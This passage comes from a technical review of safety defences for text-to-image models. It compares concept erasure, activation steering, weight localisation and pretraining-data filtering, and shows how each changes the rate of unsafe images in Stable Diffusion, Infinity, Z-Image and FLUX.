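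The team also varied the layer where the loss was applied, while keeping the prompt and the updated block the same. With the loss in the first block, 0.75% of images were unsafe, but the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from about 31 to 18.72. With the loss on the attention output of the last block, 2.47% of images were unsafe and the CLIP score was 30.14. This is good evidence that it matters where the loss is applied. The team did not test whether the first block is the best one to update, which would require keeping the loss in the last block and training a different block, such as the sixth.

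*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) intervenes much later in the same text encoder, at the tenth of its 12 layers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In the nudity experiments, up to 32 of 3,072 features can be active for each token. To suppress a concept, the method encodes words that describe it and subtracts the resulting features from the activations for the user's prompt. The unsafe-image rate on I2P fell from 17.8% to 0.36%.

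The comparison between HiRM and Concept Steerers suggests that no single layer of the encoder is necessary for a very low rate on I2P. Both methods use the same nine terms to describe nudity and start from the same rate. But the comparison doesn't show that the first and tenth layers work about equally well, because the two methods make different kinds of change, and Kim and Ghadiyaram trained their autoencoder on the I2P prompts that they later used for testing.

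### CAD and its two-way test

A localisation method can estimate the effect of the edit itself, which avoids the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. CAD, from Nguyen and colleagues, does this for individual weights. It starts with $J$, a measure of how strongly a concept affects the model. For erasure, $J$ is the average squared difference between the noise predictions for the concept's name and for an empty prompt, the same difference that ESD reverses.

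Zeroing each weight separately and measuring $J$ again would take far too long, so the team approximates the change with the gradient. If $\tilde w$ is the model after setting a small group of weights $S$ to zero, then

$$J(w) - J(\tilde w) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Each weight's score is its term in this sum, $w\,\partial J/\partial w$. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 3 has a score of 0.6, so setting it to zero should lower $J$ by about 0.6. If the gradient is −3, the score is −0.6 and setting the weight to zero should raise $J$. The team checked the approximation by zeroing random groups of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes correlated well with the actual ones.

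To remove nudity, they zeroed the 0.075% of weights with the highest scores for the word "naked". They then tried to increase nudity by zeroing the 0.1% of weights with the most negative scores. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet found in pictures generated from the I2P prompts.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 798 | 761 |
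| Weights with the highest scores set to zero | 43 | 277 |
| Weights with the most negative scores set to zero | 991 | 786 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity detections fell by 95% in one direction and rose by 24% in the other. Unlike the low counts from AEGIS's random heads, the rise is hard to explain as damage to the model. To produce more nudity, the model must still be able to draw people, and zeroing weights at random is unlikely to help it do so. The scores therefore seem to indicate whether a weight pushes the picture toward or away from nudity.

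Two other measurements support the fall in detections. The CLIP score on harmless captions barely changed, from 31.32 to 31.30, and the FID improved. The team reports neither score for the model with more nudity.

The two edits use different weights and different definitions of $J$, so they still don't test one mechanism in both directions. For the increase, $J$ is the negative of the model's training error on pictures of the concept, so the data differ too. A stricter test would take one set of weights, set them to zero to reduce nudity, and double their original values to increase it. The study also had no random-weight control for nudity, and the increase was only 3% in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

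A further experiment weakens the claim that a concept is stored only in the highest-scoring weights. The team doubled the weights that oppose an object instead of zeroing those that support it. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over ten objects such as churches and parachutes.

| Change to the model | Erased object (lower is better) | Other objects (higher is better) |
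| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Supporting weights set to zero | 1.6% | 70.4% |
| Opposing weights multiplied by 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Opposing weights doubled | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| Opposing weights tripled | 0.2% | 35.8% |

Doubling the opposing weights worked almost as well as zeroing the supporting ones and had nearly the same side effects. Editing the supporting weights is therefore effective but not necessary, so CAD fails the second of Hase and colleagues' conditions, at least for objects. Multiplying the opposing weights by 1.5 did not reduce recognition of the object at all, which is a little strange because the linear approximation predicts half as much change in $J$ as doubling.

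Zeroing the supporting weights did not destroy the model's ability to produce nudity, either. Attackers with full access to the edited model could still make it produce nudity in 68% to 69% of attempts. The edit may have blocked only the usual way of producing it.

### Moving the same defence around the model

Nguyen and colleagues also ran CAD on four parts of the denoiser, using the same scoring rule and the same ten objects. This design is close to ideal because only the part of the denoiser was meant to vary.

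| Weights that CAD could set to zero | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

The feedforward layers did best on both safety and utility, so neither a trade-off between the two nor the data can explain their lead. But the parts of the model differ in size, and the team does not report how many weights it zeroed in each part or how much the outputs changed.

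Although cross-attention did so badly here, AEGIS steers mainly cross-attention heads in the same image model and keeps harmless pictures intact. The concepts differ, but so do the interventions, and removing weights may damage a part of the model that can be steered without damage. The best place to intervene may therefore depend on the kind of change being made.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the answer can also depend on the model. They developed Conditioned Activation Transport, which steers activations using 2,300 pairs of similar prompts. In one pair, both prompts describe a spiderweb tattoo on a person's elbow, but the unsafe one adds a swastika in the centre. They trained on 90% of the pairs and compared steering the text part of each model, the vision part, or both. The table shows the unsafe-image rates.

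| Part steered | Z-Image | Infinity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.91% | 31.74% |
| Text only | 2.17% | 30.43% |
| Vision only | 35.65% | 33.04% |
| Both | 6.96% | 4.78% |

Z-Image is a diffusion transformer, and Infinity builds a picture from discrete tokens. For each model, the three steered versions used the same steering method and strength, and their CLIP scores differed by at most 0.02. The paper's conclusion that steering both parts works best is true only for Infinity. In Z-Image, steering the text part alone produced about 5 unsafe images out of 230, compared with 16 for steering both parts.

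In Infinity, steering either part alone had almost no effect, but steering both eliminated about 62 of 73 unsafe images. This matters for localisation because a researcher who tested the parts only separately would have concluded that neither mattered. Each part may be able to supply the unsafe content when the other does not. Or steering both may work better simply because it changes the model more, since the team did not increase the strength when it steered only one.

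The most favourable evidence for localisation comes from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*. They studied models that, like Infinity, generate a picture at a series of increasing resolutions, or scales. Their method, LoCo, considers every combination of layer, scale and position in the picture. For each one, it measures how much information the position takes from the words for the concept:

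$$\text{score} = \Big\lVert \Big[\sum_{j \in I} a_{j}^{1} v_j^{1};\ \dots;\ \sum_{j \in I} a_{j}^{H} v_j^{H}\Big] \Big\rVert$$

Here $I$ is the set of tokens that name the concept, $a_j^h$ is the attention from the position to token $j$ in head $h$, $v_j^h$ is that token's value vector, and $H$ is the number of heads. LoCo averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the top 5% of combinations. It then trains small additional matrices that act only there, so that a prompt such as "a topless woman" produces what the original model would produce for "a person".

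The team compared different ways of restricting the training on Infinity, using NudeNet to count nudity in pictures from the I2P prompts.

| Where training can change the model | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere (original model) | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| Whole model | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |
| Selected layers | 96 | 33.21 | 28.16 |
| Selected scales | 159 | 48.24 | 26.85 |
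| Selected layers and scales | 87 | 31.87 | 30.04 |
| Selected layers, scales and positions | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |

LoCo's full selection has the best result in every column, except that the original model has better utility scores. Its lead over whole-model training is only seven detections and may not be due to where the model was changed. The whole-model figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for S-VARE, a rival defence. If the row is S-VARE, the training objective differs too, because LoCo adds a loss term that preserves ten unrelated concepts. How much is changed also matters. Selecting 3% of combinations left 88 detections, while selecting 10% left 59 but raised the FID to 32.14.

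A better comparison keeps the share at 5% and changes only how the team picks the combinations. The next table gives two CLIP scores on Infinity, each averaged over 500 prompts.

| Combinations changed | Match to the erased concept (lower is better) | Match to the rest of the scene (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
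| Bottom 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |

Unlike AEGIS's random heads, the random combinations were both worse at removing the concept and more harmful to the rest of the picture. This is good evidence that LoCo's choice of where to change the model matters, though repeated draws and matched strength would make it stronger.

Jiang and colleagues also addressed the third of Hase and colleagues' conditions, that no other place should work better. They tested every block formed by one layer and one scale. The best block lowered the concept score by 0.102, while LoCo's selection lowered it by 0.099 and took much less compute to find. They did not test individual positions, so a better selection might exist.

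Localisation helped here, although causal tracing did not help in GPT-J, because LoCo's localisation and editing target almost the same quantity. LoCo measures how strongly the concept's words influence a position, and its training is then designed to cancel that influence. In GPT-J, tracing measured which activations could restore a true answer, while most of the edits were meant to insert a false one.

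### Keeping the place and varying the change

LoCo also has a version without training, which replaces the concept's words with neutral ones at the selected combinations. With the same selection method, this left 55 nudity detections on Infinity, compared with 75 after training, but the FID rose from 29.90 to 52.42. With the same localisation, the trained version is therefore slightly less safe but produces much better pictures.

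Comparing two versions of HiRM tests whether the direction of the change matters. Training moves the last block's output for nudity prompts towards random vectors in one version, and towards a "safe" target, the original output minus a nudity direction, in the other.

| HiRM target | I2P, unsafe | MMA-Diffusion, unsafe | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 17.80% | 67.90% | – |
| Random vectors | 0.96% | 8.00% | 8.05 |
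| Safe target | 0.66% | 3.30% | 6.75 |

The random target achieved 98% of the safe target's reduction on I2P and 93% on MMA-Diffusion. Moving the output for nudity prompts away from its usual value was therefore enough for most of the safety gain, even without a meaningful direction. The safe target improved image quality and resistance to adversarial prompts. However, it used additional prompt pairs to find the nudity direction, and the team trained the two versions for different lengths of time, so the direction alone may not explain these improvements.

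Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared several kinds of steering with the same prompt pairs and in the same parts of the model. All of them fit the formula

$$z' = z + \alpha\, g(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z) - \bar z\big)$$

where $z$ is a token's activation and $\bar z$ is the average over all tokens. The map $T$ predicts what a safe activation would look like, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the gate $g$ is 1 if the steering should act and 0 otherwise. The simplest map adds the difference between the average safe and average unsafe activation. Linear-ACT rescales and shifts each dimension separately, and an affine map can also mix dimensions. Conditioned Activation Transport uses a small neural network, which can move different unsafe activations in different directions.

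The network has an optional penalty for changing activations that are already safe. With $z_u$ and $z_s$ as the activations for the unsafe and safe prompts in a pair, its loss is

$$\lVert z_s - T(z_u)\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert z_s - T(z_s)\rVert$$

The second term is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The table gives the best reported version of each method.

| Map | Z-Image, unsafe | Z-Image, CLIP | Infinity, unsafe | Infinity, CLIP |
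| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 33.91% | 0.35 | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Constant shift | 9.57% | 0.34 | 12.17% | 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT | 2.61% | 0.22 | 2.61% | 0.16 |
| Affine map | 8.70% | 0.25 | 3.48% | 0.10 |
| Network without penalty | 9.13% | 0.34 | 11.30% | 0.25 |
| Network with penalty | 6.96% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

Linear-ACT has the lowest unsafe-image rates, but its CLIP scores show that it badly damages harmless pictures. The more useful comparison is therefore between the constant shift and the network with the penalty. On Infinity, the network produced about 11 unsafe images out of 230 and the constant shift about 28, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On Z-Image the counts were 16 and 22, a difference that could easily be chance. Since the prompt pairs were the same, the Infinity result is evidence that the form of the change matters even with the data held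 fixed.

The team attributes the network's advantage to its ability to learn nonlinear maps, but the table suggests that the penalty may matter more. Without the penalty, the network was only one image better than the constant shift on Z-Image, and on Infinity it was two images better but had a much lower CLIP score. Most of its advantage appeared when the team added the penalty, which changes the objective, and the team reports no affine map trained with the same penalty. If such a map did equally well, the nonlinear form would explain little of the advantage. The network also had more chances to do well, because the team tried it both with and without the penalty and reported the best settings for each method.

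Jiang and colleagues also tested Conditioned Activation Transport on Infinity. It left the fewest nudity detections of all the defences they tested, reducing them from 211 to 25, but the CLIP score fell from 31.40 to 13.09 and the model often drew generic clothed figures whatever the prompt. In the developers' own test, the CLIP score fell by only 0.01 on their scale, or about 3%. The two teams used different prompts and may have used different settings. Given how much the results differ, a comparison between methods may depend as much on tuning as on where and how the model is changed.

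## How far does pretraining data set the rate of unsafe images?

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model on different sets of images. Removing the unsafe images from the original training set lowered the share of unsafe output from 20.6% to 16.6%. Pretraining data therefore has a measurable causal effect, but most of the unsafe output must have some other source.

### The dose curve

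The team trained a new copy of the same 1.2-billion-parameter diffusion transformer on each training set for 100,000 updates. FLUX and Midjourney generated the training pictures, and the classifier LlavaGuard sorted them into safe and unsafe using nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and animal cruelty. The original set was 1.2% unsafe. To make the other sets, the team either removed the unsafe pictures, to reach 0%, or duplicated them, to reach 5% and 9.6%. The 5% and 9.6% sets therefore contain more copies but no new unsafe pictures.

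Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. The table gives the percentage that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training set | All prompts | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |

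The training set made no detectable difference with safe prompts. The whole effect came from the other 9,000 prompts, which the team calls adversarial. Many of these came from sites such as civitai.com and reflect what real users type, so the result applies to anyone who asks for unsafe pictures, not only to skilled attackers.

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. The team describes it with a formula in which $p$ is the unsafe share of the training set and $q$ the unsafe share of the output, both in per cent:

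$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

At $p = 1.2$ the fraction is one half, so the original training set would already produce half of the largest possible effect. The flattening is plain in the raw figures, but the halfway point is much less certain, because a formula with four adjustable parameters was almost guaranteed to fit an experiment with only four doses closely.

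Friedrich and colleagues estimate that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from unsafe prompts, but that figure is measured against the artificially enriched 5% set. Measured against the original set, filtering lowers the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. Filtering cut nudity by 40%, from 4.5% of all pictures to 2.7%, but violence by only 9%. Image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the original.

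### Proportion, count and exposure

A training set with more unsafe pictures usually has a higher proportion of them too, and the model sees unsafe pictures more often during training. Any of the three could drive the dose curve. If a set has $N$ pictures, of which $U$ are unsafe, and training consists of $S$ updates on $B$ pictures each, then the proportion $p$ and the exposure $E$ are

$$p = \frac{U}{N}, \qquad E = p\,B\,S$$

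Each main run used $B = 256$ and $S = 100{,}000$, which makes 25.6 million viewings. The exposures below follow from these settings.

| Training pictures | Unsafe pictures | Proportion | Exposure | Unsafe output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 0.31 million | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1.2% | 0.31 million | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 0.31 million | 23.5% |
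| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 2.46 million | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000, with repeats | 9.6% | 2.46 million | 26.4% |

The number of unsafe pictures in the training data does not determine the rate of unsafe output. Training on 96,000 unsafe pictures gave 20.6% unsafe output when they were in a set of 8 million and 26.2% when they were in a set of 1 million. Reducing the number to 12,000 while keeping the larger set's proportion of 1.2% made no significant difference. With only 1,200 unsafe pictures the rate rose, which the team attributes to the lack of variety in such a small training set.

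Exposure is harder to rule out because it rises with the proportion in every row. The model saw each of the 96,000 unsafe pictures about 3 times in the large set and about 26 times in the small one. The team therefore trained another model on a set that was 0.6% unsafe and continued to 200,000 updates. Doubling the exposure this way raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. A model trained on twice the proportion, 1.2%, had seen about the same number of unsafe pictures after 100,000 updates, but its rate was 20.0%.

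However, the gap between 18.8% and 20.0% is small. Each rate comes from 4,000 prompts, with a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the team trained the 0.6% model only once. Longer training also doubled the number of safe pictures the model saw. The experiment is good evidence that the rate stops rising as training continues, but weaker evidence that proportion matters at equal exposure. Friedrich and colleagues therefore limit their claim about proportion to a fixed training budget.

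### How much do the results vary between training runs?

Two models trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order. To measure this variation, the team trained five models on the original set and five on the filtered set, then generated 10,000 pictures from each model with each of five random seeds. The rate of unsafe images ranged from 20.6% to 22.9% for models trained on the original set and from 11.4% to 20.1% for those trained on the filtered set. The ranges don't overlap, and the averages, 21.8% and 17.7%, again differ by about four points.

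The published grids probably contain an error, because in both the first row is identical to the first column. The row should show one model with five generation seeds, and the column should show five models with one generation seed. Without that row and column, the ranges are 20.8% to 22.9% and 13.5% to 20.1%, so the conclusion still holds.

The filtered models' individual averages range from 14.5% to 19.3%, so a difference of two or three points between single training runs could be chance.

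### Where the remaining unsafe pictures come from

The team calls the 16.6% that remains after filtering "the floor". They tried to lower it by changing one part of the set-up at a time, with one training run for each change.

| Filtered model | Unsafe output |
| --- | --- |
| Default | 16.6% |
| Trained only on pictures that four classifiers all judged safe | 13.6% |
| Trained on real web photographs | 23.1% |
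| With CLIP as the text encoder | 14.7% |
| With SafeCLIP as the text encoder | 9.6% |

Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed may explain part of the floor. At least two of the three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the pictures it had passed, which the team considers far too few to explain the floor. They are probably too few to explain all of it, but the team's own dose curve suggests that about 1% contamination adds roughly four points to the rate of unsafe images. The stricter filter lowered the rate by three points, though that drop could be chance, given the variation between runs. If missed pictures do contribute, pretraining data matters somewhat more than the headline figures suggest.

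The result for real photographs is outside that variation. A model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs produced more unsafe pictures than the default model, whose training data still included 96,000 unsafe pictures. The choice of safe training pictures can evidently matter as much as removing unsafe ones.

Some of the images counted in the floor may be safe ones flagged by mistake. After 25,000 updates, when the pictures were probably still malformed, the filtered model's rate was 29% to 34%, about twice its final value. AEGIS's random heads had the opposite problem, because ruined pictures were counted as safe. The final pictures are better, but the three other classifiers' estimates of the floor range from 9.2% to 19.3%.

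### What the safer text encoder contributes

SafeCLIP had the largest beneficial effect. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (*Safe-CLIP*, 2023) made it by fine-tuning CLIP on 165,000 sets, each containing a safe caption, its picture, an unsafe version of the caption and an unsafe picture. Training moves the vector for the unsafe caption towards the original vector for the safe one, while extra terms in the loss keep the vectors for safe captions where they were. The vector that the denoiser receives for a violent scene should then be closer to the vector for a harmless scene with the same people and places.

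Ordinary CLIP is the fairest comparison because the default encoder, T5-Gemma, has a different architecture. Pairing each of the two encoders with each of the two training sets gives the full two-by-two design that was missing for AEGIS.

| | Original training set | Filtered training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

On average, filtering lowers the rate by 3.6 points and SafeCLIP lowers it by 5.3. The interaction is only 0.4 points, so each measure works about equally well with or without the other. The CLIP score for ordinary captions fell slightly, from 0.258 to 0.252 on the filtered set.

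The 5.3 points can't be attributed to mechanism rather than data, because SafeCLIP changes one component, the encoder, by training it on 165,000 unsafe captions and as many unsafe pictures. The comparison separates the effect of the denoiser's training data from that of the choice of encoder, but it doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of its additional data.

### Removing an unsafe direction from the encoder

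The team also tested whether the floor depends on a single direction in the output of T5-Gemma. They averaged the encoder's vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $u$. During generation they removed the part of the encoder's output $c$ that lay along it:

$$c' = c - (c \cdot u)\,u$$

They generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, and repeated the test with a random direction of the same length.

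| Change to the encoder's output | Unsafe output, with 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.6% ± 1.1 |
| Unsafe direction removed | 16.8% ± 1.2 |
| Random direction removed | 15.4% ± 1.1 |

Removing the unsafe direction did not help, and the figures make it unlikely that chance hid a benefit. The paper's first version, from May 2026, had attributed the floor to the text encoder's pretraining. After this test, the November revision dropped that explanation and pointed to the denoiser instead.

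The null result for steering covers only one direction, which the team found by simple averaging and removed from the text encoder of a model that had never trained on flagged pictures. An average over nine kinds of harm may not represent any of them well, since nudity and animal cruelty have little in common. A denoiser that learned from unsafe pictures might also respond more strongly to the direction, but the team tested only the filtered model. The result does not directly apply to AEGIS, in which Huang and colleagues steer attention heads inside the denoiser.

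Steering along a direction in a text encoder has also reduced unsafe images. In *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) first subtracted the vectors for two contrasting prompts, but the resulting direction changed other features of the picture as well. They then trained a vector so that adding it to an unsafe prompt moved the denoiser's noise prediction away from the unsafe concepts. Each token receives a multiple of the same vector, so this is still a single direction. It reduced the share of inappropriate pictures on I2P from 40% to 12% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with only a small loss in CLIP score.

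The two studies use different models and prompts, but their results are compatible. Steering a model along one direction can make its images safer even if the unsafe content does not depend on that direction, much as editing a layer can change a fact that the layer does not store.

### Unsafe pictures from safe parts

Friedrich and colleagues now think the floor probably comes from the denoiser's ability to combine harmless things into something unsafe. A model that can draw a person lying on the ground and a pool of red liquid may not need to have seen a murder scene. Diffusion models can certainly combine concepts this way. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found that a model trained on simple synthetic images could produce combinations absent from its training set. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev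 and colleagues, 2025) used a harmless proxy and found that filtering a concept from the training data made it only modestly harder to generate.

The floor also seems to come more from chance than from a fixed set of dangerous prompts. Over 16 attempts each, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, about 40% sometimes did, and 2% did every time.

However, the team did not test the explanation directly, for example by removing red liquids from the training set and counting the bloody scenes. The failed encoder test supports it only weakly, because SafeCLIP shows that changing the whole encoder can lower the floor by about a third. Neither the flagged pictures nor the one direction accounts for all the unsafe output, and the experiments do not yet show how much of the rest comes from the encoder, the denoiser and classifier errors.

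### Safe fine-tuning makes the models less safe

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining to make its pictures more attractive. Unsafe output rose in every model after the team fine-tuned it on about 3,100 high-quality pictures that none of the four classifiers had flagged.

| Unsafe share of original training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
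| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | +8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | +6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | +4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | +5.8 |

The paper emphasises that the order of the models stayed the same and that the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated shrank only from 9.8 points to 6.9. But the gap that matters to a developer deciding whether to filter the original set shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, which is small enough to be chance.

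Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar effect in models with safety training. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, they took models treated with ESD and fine-tuned them on pictures of Pokémon. In the worst of three set-ups, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. They concluded that fine-tuning had undone the safety training. This can't explain the rise in the filtered model, which had no safety training.

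Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so it also draws unsafe scenes more convincingly. Alternatively, overtraining may have damaged the model's output, because 20,000 updates on so few pictures means about 1,600 passes through the set. When the team repeated this schedule with the SafeCLIP model, it produced artefacts that triggered the classifier. But a much shorter run of 1,000 updates still raised the rate by 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 with SafeCLIP, so heavy overtraining does not fully explain the increase. Fine-tuning on an equally small random sample of the original safe pictures would show whether the increase depends on the attractive pictures or whether any further training has the same effect.

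### Pretraining data can change how well steering works

*No Safe Dose* does not test a steering defence such as AEGIS, so it leaves open whether steering works equally well on clean and contaminated models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in language models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on clean web text, with or without added posts from the forum 4chan, and then steered 30 attention heads away from toxic language. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and uses prediction error on ordinary text to measure damage.

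| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, training on toxic 4chan posts made the model worse. With weak steering, the model trained on those posts was less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, and steering damaged it less. The team's explanation is that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts, so steering can suppress it with fewer side effects. In some support of this, simple classifiers applied to the model's attention heads identified toxic text more accurately after the model was trained on 4chan.

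If image models behave similarly, a steering defence's success would depend partly on the unsafe pictures in the model's pretraining data. It would then make little sense to credit a fixed share of the gain to the mechanism and the rest to data. Friedrich and colleagues have released their trained models to researchers, who could apply AEGIS to the 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% versions and compare the reductions at equal image quality.

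## Does success on unseen attacks, concepts and models point to a mechanism?

Developers often support a mechanism claim by testing their defence on unseen attacks, concepts or models. A defence that had only learned its unsafe examples should fail on prompts that look nothing like them. If it succeeds, the old and new prompts may share a cause inside the model, and the defence may have found it. Huang and colleagues make this argument for AEGIS. They chose its heads using visual synonym prompts, found that it also stopped explicit and adversarial prompts, and concluded that it captures "shared safety-relevant pathways".

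The strength of this argument depends on how often defences transfer for other reasons. Let $T$ be successful transfer, $M$ the mechanism claim and $D$ the data explanation. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid T)}{P(D \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid M)}{P(T \mid D)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(D)}$$

Suppose 90% of defences that target a shared cause transfer to new prompts. If 30% of defences that succeed because of their training examples also transfer, seeing a defence transfer triples the odds that it targets a shared cause. If that figure is 80% instead, the odds rise by only an eighth.

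### Unseen attacks

Huang and colleagues' own results suggest that transfer is common among defences that don't localise anything. These are the unsafe-image rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Defence | Approach | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| AEGIS | Localisation | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
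| CAD | Localisation | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| SAeUron | Localisation | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| AdvUnlearn | Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| ESD | Training | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Broad transfer does not show that a defence localises the concept. AdvUnlearn, a trained defence, had low failure rates on all four prompt sets, while SAeUron, which does localise the concept, failed on most prompts outside I2P.

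AdvUnlearn's results are slightly better than they look. On MMA-Diffusion it trails AEGIS by seven points, but 77 of the 79 exposed body parts the detector found in its images were armpits. On Ring-A-Bell it let through one unsafe image out of 95 and AEGIS let through nine, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But AdvUnlearn trained on adversarial prompts, so Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion were less new to it than to AEGIS. Visual synonyms are a fairer test of transfer, and AdvUnlearn still stopped most of the unsafe images there.

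Violence is a second example. SafeCLIP, the text encoder fine-tuned on unsafe captions and pictures, reduced the rate on visual synonym prompts from 0.65 to 0.05 and on Ring-A-Bell from 0.49 to 0.04. AEGIS reached 0.00 and 0.03. Huang and colleagues expected defences in the text encoder to work poorly against visual synonyms because the wording is harmless. SafeCLIP did work poorly against them for nudity, where the rate was still 0.49, but not for violence.

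The other attacks were also not entirely new to AEGIS. It takes the direction of its push from the explicit prompt "A photo of a nude person", so I2P tests it on the kind of wording that its anchor already contains. The team made the Ring-A-Bell prompts by optimising I2P prompts, so the two sets are not independent tests. Adversarial prompts also have to preserve the forbidden meaning in the text encoder to produce nudity. A defence that pushes away from that meaning therefore has a good chance of stopping them, regardless of how its developers chose the heads.

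More fundamentally, a defence based on examples may also work on new ones. The image model learned what nudity looks like from its pretraining data, and it already represents many different nude pictures in similar ways. A few examples may be enough to identify that representation, in which case most of the generalisation comes from pretraining. Both fine-tuning and steering can benefit from this.

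*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* shows that a defence may need very few examples. The defence stores the model's attention outputs for areas of bare skin and suppresses similar outputs in later pictures. On FLUX.1-dev and about 1,000 adversarial prompts, stored outputs from a single picture reduced the unsafe-image rate from 43.2% to 9.4%, and outputs from eight pictures reduced it to 8.9%. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't come from having many examples. It may still depend on the kind of example, since the picture shows exactly what the defence should suppress.

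AEGIS also resisted an attacker who knew about the defence, but this is better evidence that the defence is robust than that its choice of heads explains the safety gain. A defence can resist attacks for reasons unrelated to which heads it uses, and the version with random heads, which ruins the pictures, would probably resist them too.

### Unseen concepts

New kinds of harm are a harder test than new wordings of the same harm. Xue and colleagues designed their defence, SafeDIG, to transfer from six of I2P's harm categories to the seventh, sexual content.

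Their safe and harmful prompts differ only in the unsafe part, so the difference between the two sets of activations, $a$, points from harmful to safe. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences:

$$z = E(a), \qquad \hat a = D(z), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The encoder $E$ calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder $D$ uses the features to reconstruct the difference. The second term of the loss penalises using many features at once.

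After training on the six source categories, the team freezes the encoder and retrains only the decoder on a small sample from the new category, sexual content. They regard the encoder as a reusable dictionary of safety features and the decoder as the part that adapts to a new harm. If features learned from the first six categories also work for sexual content, the seven harms may have something in common inside the model.

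While the model generates, SafeDIG changes its activations in one of two ways. "Blend" moves an activation part of the way towards its reconstruction, and "Repel" pushes it away from a reconstruction based only on harmful features:

$$a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,\hat a \qquad \text{or} \qquad a' = a - \gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}} - a)$$

A procedure called routing selects in advance where to intervene and which of the two operations to use. In these formulas, $a$ is an ordinary activation, because there is no safe version of the user's prompt to subtract. The encoder therefore receives a different kind of input than it was trained on, so we can be less certain that its features represent safety.

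The table gives the percentage of unsafe pictures from the I2P prompts and, in brackets, the percentage of prompts with at least one.

| Model | Sexual, undefended | Sexual, SafeDIG | All categories, undefended | All categories, SafeDIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | 16.49 (44.56) | 7.98 (30.29) | 24.74 (53.97) | 11.51 (38.01) |
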